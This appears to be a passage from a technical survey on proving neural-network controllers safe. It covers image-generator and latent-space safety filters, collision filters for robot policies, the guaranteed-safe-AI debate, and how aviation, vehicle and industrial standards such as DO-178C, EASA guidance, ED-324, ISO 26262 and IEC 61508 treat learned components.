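Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's networks for small photographs classified 57% of test images correctly and was provably correct on 35% when every pixel could change by up to 8/255. A similar network classified 84% correctly and was provably correct on 66% when every pixel could change by up to 2/255.

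The language part of a policy raises the same problem. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the next-word output of GPT-2, a text model with 124 million parameters, under tiny changes to its internal representation of the input. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated all wrong certificates in 450 tests, but reduced the share of cases certified at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. The tests are good evidence for the bound but do not prove it.

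### A network in place of the camera

For the braking car, the dangerous states are those with $d < v^2/12$. No formula describes the matching set of images, which would have to include every picture of an obstacle that is too close.

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way around this problem for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and a network uses the image to estimate the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

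The team trained another network, a generator, to produce the image the camera would take. Its inputs are $p$, $\theta$ and two extra numbers for anything else that varies, such as how much of a painted dash is in view. They fed the generator's output into the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and the conditions to prove are now about positions and angles.

They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. The cells where the analysis is inconclusive are near the runway's edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and then stops changing,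 so the result holds at all later times.

This required several simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16, and replaced the original image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. It also cut off the ends of the range for the two extra inputs, because the generator often produced faulty images there.

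The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the proof does not cover snow or a second aircraft. To test the generator, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. This test revealed that one generator, which they rejected, drew only the gaps between the painted dashes. But a small distance does not guarantee safety, because the controller might react differently to two similar images, just as the braking policy acts differently at 19.2 and 19.4 m/s.

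Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied the idea to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. An earlier verifier, using a grayscale image generator, had left 38% of the cells unresolved. The new procedure resolved all 10,000 in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. Most of the failures were unavoidable, because even at the model's strongest braking, 7.9 m/s², no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the states.

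For colour images, the team built a new generator whose extra inputs each stand for a physical condition, such as lighting, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. With it they settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, but they had to replace the original attention-based distance estimator with a simpler one. An attention-based estimator of the original size was more accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres against 38 for the simple one, but much harder to verify. In a separate test of about ten hours each, the team verified 10 cells with the attention-based estimator and 120 with the simple one.

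Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. Its training images came from a driving simulator, so the proof also doesn't account for differences between simulated and real images.

### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Some hazards are hard to describe even when exact positions are known. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets from the wrong end will spill them, but writing equations for the bag and its contents would be very difficult. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) have a person label images in which sweets have spilled, and they train the rest from data.

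Their filter has three learned parts. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative when the latent $z$ shows a failure. A value function then satisfies the same kind of equation as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability,

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V$ turns negative once a spill is unavoidable, even if nothing has fallen out yet. The filter uses $V$ to override the policy just as a filter based on exact reachability does.

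In one simulation the latent has 544 numbers, too many to compute $V$ on a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates it from imagined runs. On a simulated car simple enough for an exact solution, the filter avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, compared with 246 for a filter trained on the car's true position. When a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others, it knocked one over in 20% of runs with the filter and 36% without it. On a real arm with a deliberately bad policy, the filter reduced spills by 63.6%, which matches a fall from 11 spills in 15 runs to 4.

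Nakamura and colleagues don't claim a proof. They point out that the classifier and the world model are both learned, so even a perfectly computed $V$ could offer no assurance beyond what their training data support. When they left right turns out of the training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error is cautious, but Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, report that these filters can also confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. Their version also avoids latents where the world model is uncertain. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with the latent from the next image and assumes the worst case within the range of recent errors.

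Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, explain the main obstacle to proving something about the real robot from its latent. The compression may give a safe state and a dangerous one the same latent, and then no filter that uses only the latent can distinguish them.

Conformal prediction gives the filter a statistical guarantee. The filter gives each proposed action a danger score, and engineers collect the scores of 99 actions known to lead to failure. If the filter accepts only actions that score below all 99, it accepts a new dangerous action with a probability of at most 1%. This bound holds however poor the latent representation is. It assumes that new dangerous actions come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, and that the backup policy always keeps a recoverable robot recoverable. The bound applies to one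 action at a time, so the guarantee weakens over a long task.

A poor latent makes the filter block many safe actions. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block every dangerous action only by also blocking at least those 200 safe ones. They compared three latents in a navigation task: the world model's own, one from a world model also trained on safety labels, and one from a separate encoder trained only on those labels. With the separate encoder, the filter blocked the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals.

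*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter to enforce whichever safety constraint an instruction describes in words. The filter reduced collisions compared with no filter, but when it worked from images, collision rates stayed high on a grabbing task and a wiping task.

### Collision filters around vision-language-action policies

To guard against collisions, engineers can build a map of the obstacles from depth cameras and put a barrier-function filter between the policy and the arm. This avoids the latent representation, so the proof concerns only geometry and doesn't depend on the policy's size.

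In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask a vision-language model to name the most dangerous obstacle in the scene. A detector finds that object in the image, depth measurements give its shape, and a program encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second ellipsoid around the robot's hand. They also built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 1,600 episodes in which household objects stand in or near the robot's path. They report that the filter improved collision avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

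The theorem guarantees that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right object and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. It doesn't cover the elbow, or any obstacle the model didn't identify. The program discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, to remove stray readings. If some of those points belong to the handle of a pan, the ellipsoid may not enclose the handle, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

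*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. Its barrier function is a solution to Poisson's equation, which is solved again as obstacles move. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 2 metres, solving $h'' = -2$ with $h = 0$ at both walls gives $h = x(2 - x)$, which is zero at each wall and positive between them. The same equation in three dimensions gives a smooth barrier for a cluttered table. The filter checks a finite set of points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between the points, so that the surface between them is protected too.

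On SafeLIBERO, the policy π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes on its own and in 91.2% with this filter, and it completed more tasks with the filter. The guarantee assumes that the obstacle map is never too small, that the motors follow the commanded speeds closely, and that a held object doesn't slip. In the 8.8% of episodes where the arm still collided, either an assumption failed or the program didn't match the theory.

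These filters have the clearest proofs of any method for large policies, but cover only collisions. An arm can spill a drink or crush a tomato without violating a geometric constraint. The latent filters address such hazards, but their guarantees are weaker.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this form for advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, calls for a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. It has the same structure as a proof about the braking car, but someone has to write $f$ and $\varphi$ for a street or a hospital.

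Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model of that world it relies on. He argued that the threats people worry about most involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model well enough and whose starting conditions nobody could measure accurately enough. The specification is also hard to write, because "do no harm" has no agreed mathematical form.

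Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it is cautious. Mobileye's RSS needs only limits on how hard cars brake, and a collision filter needs only a map that never shows obstacles as smaller than they are. The reply seems right for such hazards, to the extent that engineers can justify the limits. It is much less convincing for the bag of sweets, because the only description of that hazard is a trained classifier, and nobody has a cautious bound on the classifier's errors.

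The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding work on the proposal through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. In late 2025 the agency dropped a planned second phase of machine-learning research and shifted the programme towards general tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

AI is making proofs easier to produce. AI systems can write long proofs that a small program can check, and they can also write verifiers. Vibecheck, the verifier built with a coding agent, proved 16 of the 18 VGGNet16 instances. On a set of 200 small photographs, it settled 178, one more than α,β-CROWN.

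This helps with size, but the worst cases remain as hard as before, and no prover can certify a network that has a real counterexample, as most of the traffic-sign instances do. Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the specification. A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, and for these policies the doubtful premises are that the generator can produce every image the camera might record, or that the classifier recognises every spill. AI can suggest better premises and search for cases that break them, but engineers still have to test those premises against real cameras and spills.

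## What aviation regulators accept as evidence

An engineer with a proof, a supervisor or a long test record still has to persuade an authority to approve the machine. Aviation authorities have worked on this problem longer than most, and they start from rules meant for hand-written software.

### How ordinary flight software gets approval

Engineers begin by listing the ways in which each function of an aircraft could fail and what each failure would do. The severity of the effect determines how rare the failure must be. It also sets the software's design assurance level, from A to E, and with it the amount of evidence the authority expects. These are the usual values for large airliners:

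| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest rate allowed, per flight hour | Level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every statement, decision and condition |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | Every statement and decision |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
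| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | No rule |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | No rule |

For hardware, engineers meet these limits with records of how often parts break and with spare units that take over. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test a program long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Authorities therefore accept evidence of how a team developed and tested its software instead of a failure probability. DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, lists 71 objectives that the team must show it has met at Level A and 26 at Level D. Ordinary flight software can gain approval without a full proof or a measured failure rate.

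The standard requires an unbroken chain from requirement to code to test. For the braking car, the chain might start with "the car shall stop before the obstacle". Engineers derive a software requirement from this, such as "command 6 m/s² whenever the distance is below $v^2/12 + 2$ metres", and then write the code to meet it. Reviewers must be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran.

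This last check is structural coverage. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a car's code brakes if the driver presses the pedal, or if an obstacle is close and the car is moving. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In the first test, the pedal is up, the obstacle is close and the car is moving, so the car brakes. The second test changes only the obstacle, which is now far away, and the car doesn't brake. The third is the same as the first except that the car is standing still, and again it doesn't brake. The fourth is the same as the second except that the driver presses the pedal, and the car brakes.

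Coverage is useful mainly because it reveals code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer left in a line that releases the brakes between 19.1 and 19.3 m/s. Tests written from the requirements would probably never use a speed in that range, so the coverage report would list the line as never run, and a reviewer would ask what it was for.

### The same fault inside a network

The braking policy with the hidden spike at 19.2 m/s has this same fault, but coverage does not reveal it. A single test can reach 100% coverage of a network because every unit takes part in every computation, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

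A stricter rule would not help much. Suppose each ReLU unit must be off in at least one test and on in at least one other. Two tests satisfy this rule for all five units of the faulty policy, because every unit is off at 15 m/s and 40 metres and on at 25 m/s and 30 metres. Both tests produce the commands the engineers intended, 0 and 6 m/s², so neither reveals the spike.

Tracing also fails for trained networks. An engineer can explain the 0.6 in the hand-made policy, because it helps to set where braking starts, but the FAA's roadmap acknowledges that a trained network's weights cannot be traced to any requirement. Part of the requirement may exist only in the training data, as when engineers train a network on pictures of runways. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 to this shift from requirements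 to data.

### Learning assurance

EASA asks for evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. Its first guidance, which Aviation Today (2021) previewed, covered only systems that assist people. Applicants must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. They must also show that the network performs as required, including on new inputs and under disturbances.

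Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. The team writes requirements for the network, collects and checks the data, trains the network and verifies it on separate data. The team then converts the network into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, shows that the conversion has not degraded the network's behaviour, and verifies it again before testing the whole system.

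The operational design domain partly replaces the missing trace. EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability, according to an essay on the agency's latest draft (*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026)). An engineer who can't name the requirement behind a command can still show that the input lay within the conditions the evidence covers. For the braking car, these might be dry roads, speeds up to 20 m/s and a stationary obstacle. The data must represent this whole range, though they could still miss the spike.

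One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, asks for measurable limits on how much worse the network may do on new inputs. Learning theory offers such limits. If training picks one of $H$ possible networks using $N$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its error rate on new inputs exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

A network with 2,000 weights of 32 bits each is one of $2^{64{,}000}$ possible networks, so $H = 2^{64{,}000}$. With 200,000 training examples, the formula allows the true error rate to be 33 percentage points above the training error rate, which makes the bound almost useless. If the team instead tests the finished network on 10,000 examples not used in training, $H$ is 1, and with 95% confidence the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. That margin is still far above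 10⁻⁹, and it applies only if the aircraft meets the same mix of conditions as the test data. This helps explain why EASA expects extensive tests alongside theoretical analysis.

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications without learned components at Levels A and B. Where networks are allowed, their training must be supervised, meaning that they learn from examples with known answers, and must finish before they enter service.

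EASA also does not lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. An engineer who uses runtime assurance, with a proven supervisor monitoring the network, may want the authority to examine the supervisor at Level A and the network less strictly. That would need a stronger argument than the fact that the network is one part of the system.

EASA also classifies systems by how much authority people hand over.

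| AI level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Do not deal with it directly |
| 1A | Helps a person to perceive or understand the situation | Make every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person to choose a decision or action | Make every decision |
| 2A | Selects and carries out actions towards the person's goal | Can override it at any moment |
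| 2B | Pursues a shared goal as a teammate | Can override it at any moment |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Watch from a distance and step in when alerted |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions | Take no part |

These AI levels are separate from design assurance levels. A network that steers an airliner under a pilot's supervision would be at AI Level 2, and it would also be at design assurance Level A if the pilot could not correct its mistakes in time.

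### From guidance to rules

EASA's concept papers are not binding. They give applicants early notice of what EASA expects, and EASA can refer to them in individual certification projects. Issue 02, published in March 2024, extended the guidance beyond AI Level 1 to cover Level 2.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety*, they cover data-driven AI, from basic assistance to human–AI teaming, and are meant to bring aviation into line with the EU AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The proposal sets general standards. A further proposal, expected in 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence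 for Aviation is now open*, is to apply them to individual fields of aviation.

EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Of these, reinforcement learning matters most for controllers, since many learn this way, without examples that have known answers. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, applicants must justify the scenarios used for training as well as the data. For a controller that learns in a simulator, this presumably means showing that the simulated gusts, failures and traffic represent the real ones.

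In the draft, either a person monitors a Level 3 system remotely and steps in when it raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" takes that person's place. The automatic version resembles a runtime monitor, but its task is much broader than that of the Simplex switch in the car, which only checks one inequality. It also has to notice problems that a pilot would, such as the runway being the wrong one. If it needs its own neural network to do so, that network requires the same learning evidence.

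Issue 03 also proposes letting a board at EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant demonstrates that the system makes operations safer overall. The board could not do this for the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed minimum. Applicants could collect evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real data. The proposal would therefore give measured reliability a formal role in the decision.

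### The draft standard, ED-324

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, so a manufacturer can prepare one set of software evidence for both. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on an equivalent standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The new standard covers data, training, verification and transfer to the aircraft's hardware, while DO-178C still applies to the surrounding software.

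According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard will apply only to supervised networks that do not change in service, and only up to Level C. Applicants can't use it if the hazard analysis gives a higher level or if the network was trained by reinforcement learning.

The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

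### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the agency's 2024 roadmap as a plan to use existing methods wherever they work, start with low-criticality functions, and gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Where existing methods do not work, the applicant and the agency agree on new ones in an "issue paper" for that project.

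Collins Aerospace has taken a network through this process. The network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. It is at Level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its conditions of use, the origin of the data and the training procedure, along with the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy its requirements. That approval covers a method of showing compliance, and approving a product is a further step.

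The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) expresses less confidence in existing methods. It assesses techniques including runtime assurance, for which ASTM F3269 already provides a standard practice, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The research ended in September 2024, so the report does not account for later guidance.

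### An argument for a Level A network

For the FAA, a team led by GE Aerospace worked through a hypothetical safety case for neural networks whose failure could destroy an aircraft (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*). The networks are part of a system that uses camera images to keep the aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit. In each unit, a filter rejects images unlike the training data, and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends steering corrections to the autopilot.

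The team used the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards for software that those standards cannot handle. An applicant has to argue that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people actually want. The car that never sets off fails here.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its specification requires under foreseeable conditions.
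- **Innocuity:** any part that the specification does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because nobody can separate the parts that serve a requirement from the rest. Paul and colleagues instead have engineers list every way the learned component could contribute to an accident and show that some requirement addresses each one. The list includes wrong outputs for normal images, even though every network will sometimes produce them.

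A single network cannot detect its own wrong answer, so Paul and colleagues used three and required the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. They offer this as a simple example of a safeguard. Its obvious weakness is that networks trained on similar data may make the same mistake, in which case they agree and no alarm sounds. The team's sample network had an average squared error four to six times as large on night images as on images from other conditions, so darkness could affect all three networks at once. The sample images also come only from a camera on the right wing, and the other two camera positions would need their own images.

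The study describes what an applicant would have to show but does not supply the evidence, and it is not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that proving the list of failures complete is hard. They also leave open how to define an abnormal image, how to test whether a dataset represents complex conditions, and how to assign a failure probability to a network as engineers do for a sensor. Without that probability, nobody can show that the whole system meets the 10⁻⁹ limit.

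### Proof as certification evidence

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows formal proofs to replace some tests of ordinary software. In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined whether proofs could also replace some tests of a neural network, and they published their report in 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of a bearing from signs of wear, so that mechanics can replace the bearing in time. The properties to prove included stability, meaning that a small change in the readings changes the estimate only a little, and monotonicity, meaning that more wear never increases the estimated life.

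Monotonicity is attractive because engineers can specify it without knowing the right answer for any input. For the braking car, it requires that at a given distance a faster car never brakes less. A verifier can check this for every pair of speeds at once by comparing two copies of the network, so engineers don't have to suspect a fault at a particular speed to find it. The two-unit policy passes, but the policy with the spike fails because at 30 metres it commands braking of 6 m/s² at 19.1 m/s but none at 19.2 m/s.

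The bearing network was a cautious choice for a trial because it advises mechanics and doesn't control anything. Its inputs are also physical quantities that push the output in a known direction, unlike camera pixels. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is still exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as acceptable means of compliance. An applicant cannot yet know how much testing a proof would replace.

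### Does it matter how the network came about?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to ED-324's emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the deployed network. In meetings with industry, FAA staff have named six properties to measure: the network's agreement with the data, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the confidence in that estimate, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would write requirements for each property and show that the deployed system meets them.

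There is a good case for accepting proof of a network's behavior in place of evidence about how it was developed. A careful team can still produce a bad network, and a property that a verifier proves for every input in the operational design domain holds however the weights were produced. Aviation also already uses numbers that nobody can explain individually. Jeannin and colleagues checked the ACAS X table without tracing any score to a requirement.

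Those who want evidence about the process can reply that most behaviour is sampled rather than proved, and that the value of a sample depends on how it was collected and used. If the developers looked at the 10,000 test examples while adjusting the network, the bound of 1.2 points no longer holds, and inspecting the finished network would not reveal that they had looked. For this reason Paul and colleagues keep the data for development and qualification separate, although they too concentrate on the finished component. Implementation details also matter, because of the rounding differences that Szász and colleagues demonstrated.

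The process therefore matters less when a proof covers the deployed network over its whole domain. An authority probably still needs the process for camera-based networks, because nobody can fully describe their real inputs.

### Approvals so far

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said that its framework would allow a first AI Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Level 1 systems only assist a person. EASA and the FAA do not appear to have approved a neural controller for a function at Level A or B. EASA's (2026) account of its AI work for a September 2026 conference lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no such approval. ED-324 would not provide a route to one, because its first issue goes only up to Level C.

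## What standards for vehicles, machines and industrial plants require

Learned components have entered service faster in cars than in aircraft, and driverless cars already carry passengers. One reason is that American law lets car makers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority has to approve a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers rely largely on industry standards, which treat learned components quite differently than the standards for chemical plants and factory machines do.

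### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the harm (up to 3), how often the car is in the situation (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). The ratings set an integrity level from A to D, which determines how strictly the team must work. As a shortcut, engineers can add the three ratings, with a total of 7 giving level A and 10 giving level D. For example, brakes that fail to respond in city traffic might have severity 3 and exposure 4. If most drivers could still avoid the crash, the third rating is 2 and the level is C. If the car has no driver, the third rating is 3 and the level rises to D.

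ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when a system runs as designed on healthy hardware, such as a network failing to recognise an overturned lorry. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a working system behaves dangerously. Examples are the shiny walls that made Ivanov's verified cars crash and, for the braking policy with the spike, a speed of 19.2 m/s. When engineers find such a condition, they can redesign the system or narrow its operational design domain. They have to search for others in simulation and on the road until the estimated risk falls below a preset limit.

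ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to AI components. Engineers derive requirements for the network from the vehicle's safety goals, then show that the data, training and tests support them. For example, suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33.3 metres to stop, its camera takes ten images a second, and a pedestrian comes into view at 50 metres. The car can still stop in time if the network misses the pedestrian in eight consecutive images, but not in nine. If misses were independent, a network that misses the pedestrian in 1% of images would miss nine in a row with a probability of $10^{-18}$. But the network may miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume in every image, so the team has to measure runs of misses as well as the error rate for single images.

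UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the braking car, the main claim might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle on dry roads at up to 20 m/s. That claim depends on smaller ones, for instance that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² and that the distance reading is never more than 2 metres too long. Each needs its own evidence, such as a proof, brake tests or sensor records. UL 4600 lists topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test or number of miles. It also expects developers to keep checking the claims in service, where a distance reading 3 metres too long would refute a claim even if nobody crashed.

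This flexibility lets engineers combine proofs with measurements, but it also lets a weak argument look convincing. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

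### The UN rules on automated driving

Many countries outside the United States approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, so they need rules for judging driverless systems. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted such rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a manufacturer to present a safety case and to have a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks.

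The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the text to the participating countries as draft Regulation 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In September a working group was still revising the document that explains how to interpret the rules (GlobalAutoRegs).

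The Global Technical Regulation is a parallel text for countries that don't use the UN approval system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists its main requirements: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. A manufacturer may include a formal proof in the safety case, but this is not among the listed requirements.

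### Industrial plants

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits the probability that a system that acts only in an emergency fails when needed, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for a system that works continuously. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for a run of successes.

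| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Faultless trials needed to show the weaker emergency limit, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 29,956 |

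If a furnace starts to overheat once in ten years and its shutdown system fails one time in 500, an accident happens about once in 5,000 years. These emergency limits are much easier to test than aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By failure rate alone, a network that only has to recognise an overheating furnace could reach SIL 2 after 299 faultless trials, provided the trials represented real emergencies. However, IEC 61508 relies mainly on how a team develops its software, as aviation does, and gives statistical tests only a supporting role.

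IEC 61511 applies these principles to process plants such as refineries. It separates the system that runs the process from the safety instrumented system, which monitors a few critical measurements and shuts the process down if necessary. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard does not consider neural networks for the safety instrumented system.

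The way engineers program these systems helps explain the omission. They mostly use restricted languages, connecting standard blocks into rules such as "if the temperature passes this limit, close the valve", which colleagues can read and check. A trained network contains no such rules. For software written in a general-purpose language, IEC 61511 refers engineers to IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition advises against using AI even to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A network may still run the process as long as a separate safety system can shut it down, an arrangement much like runtime assurance.

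### A cooling tower at CERN

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, cools equipment for its Large Hadron Collider with towers that have variable-speed fans. Its engineers trained a neural network to imitate a predictive controller for these towers. In 2023 Ignacio López-Miguel and co-authors verified selected properties of the network.

One of these properties was that the fans can reach a given range of speeds. Network verifiers normally prove that a property holds for every input, but this one needs only a single suitable input. The engineers therefore had the verifier try to prove the opposite, that the speed always lies outside the range. Any counterexample is an input that puts the fans in the range, which proves the original property. Similarly, an engineer could show that the braking policy sometimes brakes gently by trying to prove that it never commands between 2 and 3 m/s².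 The proof fails at 20 m/s and 39 metres, where the policy commands 2.6 m/s².

This property covers a single evaluation of the network, so it doesn't establish that the water stays cool enough over time. Fink and colleagues survey closed-loop methods that could establish this, including reachability analysis and Lyapunov functions, but rate them as less scalable than checks on the network alone. They also considered general-purpose model checkers, which can examine the code that runs on the plant's computer and so find errors introduced when engineers convert the network. In their experience, these tools cannot handle deep networks.

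### Guidance on AI in safety systems

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 attempts to fill the gap that IEC 61508 leaves. It classifies each use of AI by its influence on the safety function. A network may make decisions within that function, only help engineers to develop it, or work elsewhere in the machine, with or without the ability to disturb the safety function.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but engineers can name the properties it needs and methods for achieving them. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. The two-unit braking policy would probably belong in Class I, a network small enough for a verifier to handle in Class II, and a vision-language-action policy in Class III. The remedies include supervisors that keep the network's commands within safe limits.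 TR 5469 contains only advice, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, adds requirements and worked examples.

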